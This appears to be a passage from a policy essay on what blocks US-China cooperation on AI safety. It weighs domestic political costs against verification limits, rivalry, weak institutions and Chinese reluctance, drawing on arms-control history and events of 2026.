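Some researchers estimate the political penalty for backing down from how leaders behave. They model a dispute in which each country can escalate or back down, calculate how leaders would act under different penalties, and look for the penalty that best fits real behaviour. *Detecting Audience Costs in International Disputes* (Kurizaki and Whang, 2015) found larger penalties for democratic leaders than for others. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, 2018) applied a different model to monthly records of military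 disputes from 1993 to 2007 and found that having a rival reduces the penalty. Leaders of democracies with rivals faced penalties roughly similar to those in autocracies that, like China, have legal rules for removing the leader.

That result probably doesn't apply to AI, because backing down from a fight is different from offering to cooperate. Studies reviewed by Goldfien find that leaders who seem to cooperate too much with a rival are punished politically at home. The method also needs many decisions to analyze, and two presidents have made perhaps a dozen on AI talks with China.

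### Sincere, afraid or both

Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican in the House, wrote in September 2026 that Beijing would be "perfectly happy to watch Washington scare America into slowing itself down", according to The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?* We can't tell from this statement whether she believes it, thinks her voters like to hear it, or both.

Votes are no better evidence of motive, because in Kreps and colleagues' model of arms control, partisan opponents and sincere hawks vote the same way.

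Beliefs and political fears also influence each other. Presidents tend to appoint people whose sincere opinions suit their politics, so even an adviser who never thinks about voters may have been chosen because of them.

It is more useful to ask whether a particular step would happen if it did its supporters no political harm, with everything else unchanged, than to estimate what percentage of the failure is due to politics. Without that harm, the United States and China might exchange testing methods but still not adopt a verified cap on training AI models. Suppose a cap needs reliable inspections, a willing China and a president who can survive the criticism, and all three are missing. Supplying any one of them would change nothing, so it makes no sense to call politics a third of the problem.

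### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Political cost at home | Leaders are more willing in private, after elections or when they have a hawkish reputation. Critics attack even harmless steps. |
| No means of verification | Officials refuse limits but accept steps that need no checking, whoever is president. Better inspection tools change their minds. |
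| Sincere belief in winning | Leaders refuse limits in private as well as in public. They become more willing when the lead shrinks or the danger grows. |
| China won't negotiate from behind | Beijing accepts talks but avoids limits, and becomes more willing as its models catch up. American elections make little difference. |
| Weak government machinery | Leaders agree and then little follows. Progress improves when agencies get staff and authority. |

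The objection that compliance is hard to verify applies mainly to limits on AI. If Jeffrey Ding's argument about complexity is right, governments also find it easier to share an idea than a method that takes practice, even when political tensions are low.

The Associated Press reported that Trump has repeatedly said the nation that leads on AI "wins". According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire thinks Chinese leaders similarly hope to win, because China is behind the United States but close enough to believe it can catch up. If both governments expect to win, both will refuse a limit on AI even if nobody at home would criticise them for accepting one.

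Another reason for China to refuse a freeze is that whoever is ahead when it begins stays ahead. Xin Qiang, a specialist on America at Fudan University, said in Global Times' *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* that AI governance should not be a tool to "lock in existing technological advantages". Global Times is a state newspaper, but the position fits China's long-standing refusal to join nuclear arms reductions on the grounds that the United States and Russia have far more weapons and should cut first.

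### Nobody in charge of the whole problem

Asia Society argues that weak institutions could hold back AI talks even if both leaders wanted them to succeed. To negotiate over frontier models, a government needs people who can test the models, authority over national security, knowledge of how a deal would affect industry, diplomats, and access to leaders who can approve a deal. Neither government has brought these together in one place.

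| What the talks need | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the Energy Department's nuclear laboratories | Several institutes, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, but no national evaluator |
| National security | The National Security Agency (NSA) and the agencies that defend computer networks | The ministries of state security and public security, and the armed forces |
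| Industrial policy | The Commerce Department | The state planning commission and the industry ministry |
| Diplomacy | The Treasury and the State Department | The foreign and commerce ministries |
| Access to the leader | Bessent, who is close to Trump | He Lifeng on trade, and Xi's chief of staff, Cai Qi, on internet regulation |

Suppose Trump and Xi ordered their governments to exchange tests for hacking ability. Bessent would lead for the United States, but the Treasury has little experience with AI and his staff is small. He would turn to the Center, which knows how to test models but can only make recommendations. The Center would need the NSA's agreement, because an executive order of June 2026 classifies the government's benchmark for hacking ability. The NSA has the expertise and political influence, but as an intelligence agency it would be an awkward choice for early meetings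 with Chinese officials. The office of the National Cyber Director has also tried to lead on frontier models.

He Lifeng would have trouble finding a counterpart for the American testers. The closest thing China has to the Center is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities, laboratories and institutes that does not test models itself. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is building the ability to test models, but it is on the American list of restricted organisations. China's internet regulator must clear AI services before the public can use them, but it specialises in content and data. The foreign ministry cannot give orders to the regulator, the planners or the security services.

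The two teams might also misunderstand each other. Chinese researchers argue that properly assessing a model's safety requires access to the model. In Washington, that can sound like a request for American technology.

The alert channel has a similar gap. Paul Triolo told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to concentrate on accidents that injure people or do great economic damage, such as an AI system knocking a hospital offline. Without domestic reporting, a government might learn about such an accident from the news.

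Scattered responsibility for AI in Washington explains slow progress after an agreement better than it explains a refusal to agree. Responsibility was just as scattered in late 2024, when the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. This shows that American disorganisation alone doesn't prevent an exchange, but it doesn't show that working with China would be easy, because Britain had a matching institute and the US government trusted Britain.

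Domestic politics is also partly responsible for the weak institutions. In April 2026 the White House pushed out the Center's new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked for Anthropic, a company in dispute with the administration. In June officials reportedly told the Center to pause publication of its evaluations. Some politicians and companies also resist stronger model reviews because they fear a licensing system that would slow America in its competition with China. Asia Society says that distrust and competition remain fundamental.

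### The same proposal from different people

The START II nuclear treaty comes close to a natural experiment. George H. W. Bush signed it in January 1993, but the Senate did not vote on it until 1996, under Bill Clinton. It passed 87–4, with 91 percent of voting Republicans in favor, according to the treaty record compiled by Kreps and colleagues. Only 32 percent of voting Republicans supported Obama's New START in 2010. Republicans were apparently willing to approve a treaty under a Democrat when a Republican had negotiated it. But the parties had moved much further apart by 2010, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

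Biden's Geneva meeting on AI and Trump's AI dialogue are similar enough to compare, but neither drew much criticism, so they can't show whether a president's reputation affects how much he is criticized for cooperating. Bessent attacked Bernie Sanders for inviting Chinese experts about two weeks before praising Trump's own talks. The two proposals weren't identical, but the episode is moderate evidence that reactions to cooperation depend on who proposes it.

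### What officials want in private

American officials wanted more from the September 2026 summit than Trump's public remarks suggested. According to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), they hoped for at least one separate round of AI talks beforehand, and their priority was a joint working group of officials with technical expertise and the authority to negotiate. After many delays, AI became one item in a meeting about trade, and in the same weeks Trump was dismissing the need for guardrails.

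One would expect this if leaders sound tougher in public than they are. But some of Trump's advisers also doubted in private that anyone could enforce an agreement, which supports the verification explanation. There is fairly good evidence that politics affected what the administration said, but much weaker evidence that politics affected what it offered China.

The official announcements are mixed evidence too. After the May summit, China announced the dialogue as a formal result, but Washington issued no matching statement. Asia Society took this as a sign that American institutions were less ready, though embarrassment would explain it equally well. Any embarrassment had evidently faded by September, when both governments published almost the same text, promising to exchange views on "risks and benefits" and set up an incident channel (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

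### Before and after elections

If leaders fear voters, they should cooperate more when an election is far away or when they expect to win it easily. Goldfien cites research suggesting that dovish leaders may wait until they are comfortably ahead in the polls before pursuing diplomacy with a rival.

The Trump White House announced the dialogue and the alert channel less than six weeks before the midterms, when Trump's party was heading for defeat in the Senate. This is moderate evidence that he did not expect these steps to lose many votes, but it is little evidence of how he would have handled a larger concession, which he might well have postponed until after the election.

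The administration went a little further towards cooperation after the election, with Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices and Trump's "joint guardrails", but it also tightened chip restrictions. Trump was due to meet Xi at the annual Asia-Pacific summit that month anyway, so the timing of these later steps is very weak evidence about the role of domestic politics.

### Steps that give nothing away

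The clearest sign that domestic politics is blocking cooperation is resistance to a step with no technical drawbacks. The best example is from the 2000s, when American officials refused to call the old nuclear laboratory exchanges with China "beneficial", though doing so would have revealed no secrets and required no inspectors. Some of them may have thought the exchanges did more harm than good, but Linton Brooks, who tried to get the word approved, blamed the Cox Report. This is strong evidence that domestic politics can stop a harmless step, though it comes from a single case long before the AI talks.

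On AI, by contrast, critics mostly left the alert channel alone, but the two governments were slow to make it work. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press before the summit that Trump and Xi only needed to "create political space" by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries. They did roughly that, but almost eight weeks later neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, EconoTimes reported. Naming an office gives away no technology and should lose few votes, so the delay seems to reflect weak administration more than fear of critics. However, eight weeks is a short time for two large governments, and they may have settled the matter privately.

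### An experiment nobody has run

Survey experiments can measure how voters would punish a president for choices that real presidents avoid. Trager and Vavreck measured a president's approval after every possible outcome of a military crisis, including war, and varied what respondents heard about the parties' positions.

An AI version of the survey could describe a Democratic or Republican president who agrees to talks, an exchange of tests or a cap with inspections, and vary whether China does the same or does nothing. If a Democrat lost more support than a Republican even for holding talks, the party label would be the cause. If opposition to a cap disappeared once respondents read that inspectors would catch any cheating, distrust of China would be the better explanation.

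Such a study would have to be large. To have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference *d* between two groups, researchers need roughly this many people in each:

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

If approval is near 50 percent, researchers would need about 75 people per group to detect the 23-point hawk's advantage that Mattes and Weeks found, but 1,600 per group to detect a 5-point difference. Testing all 12 versions at that precision would require more than 19,000 people. Researchers would also need to question officials and congressional staff, because a president's decision depends on the reaction people in Washington expect.

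### The case that politics is secondary

Trump put up with criticism from both parties for letting Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, so he could probably have put up with the milder criticism that safety talks would have drawn. He showed little interest in such talks in 2025, most likely because he didn't think they were worth having.

Voters may also care less about toughness than politicians assume. *No Love for Doves?* (2017) tested the common advice that Democrats should sound more hawkish to offset the Republican advantage on foreign policy. The researchers showed people fictional candidates who took hawkish or dovish positions on a real threat, and analysed surveys from the 2008 and 2012 elections. The results consistently contradicted the advice. Fear of looking weak can still hold a politician back even if it is mistaken, but the study suggests that a Democrat who ignored it might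 do fine.

Even if leaders faced no domestic political backlash for agreeing to a verified limit, every other obstacle would remain. Nobody could yet check a cap on training to Sacks's satisfaction, and The Straits Times notes that Beijing objects to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up. VOA reported that McGuire told a panel the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship currently allows.

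### The case that politics is decisive

Domestic politics may have most of its effect before anyone makes a proposal. Officials have little reason to spend months preparing a plan that the president could not defend. The options that reach the president are then the politically safe ones, and the lack of a backlash against them shows only that officials had already screened out the riskier ones.

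On this view, several of the other obstacles are also partly political. Burns lost his job at the Center because of his past employer. Verification tools require years of research, and Senator Hawley's bill would forbid American companies from doing that research with Chinese companies. Promises to keep the American lead make Beijing more suspicious of proposals for restraint.

New START is the best evidence for this case because most of the other obstacles were absent. Inspectors knew how to count missiles, Russia had signed, the agencies had decades of experience, and neither country expected to win an arms race outright. Obama still had to promise about $85 billion for nuclear weapons, and most Republican senators voted no. The Senate approved the treaty, so domestic politics made it expensive but did not prevent it. It might have failed if the president had had less to offer or a few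 more senators had opposed it.

This argument becomes unfalsifiable if someone traces every obstacle back to politics, but it does make at least one prediction. Democrats, many of whom want more cooperation, take control of the Senate in January 2027. If fear of Congress has been holding the administration back, it should then become more willing to exchange testing methods with China, even if its agencies and verification tools stay the same. If those agencies and tools are the main problem, the change in the Senate should matter little until some office has both the experts and the authority to negotiate.
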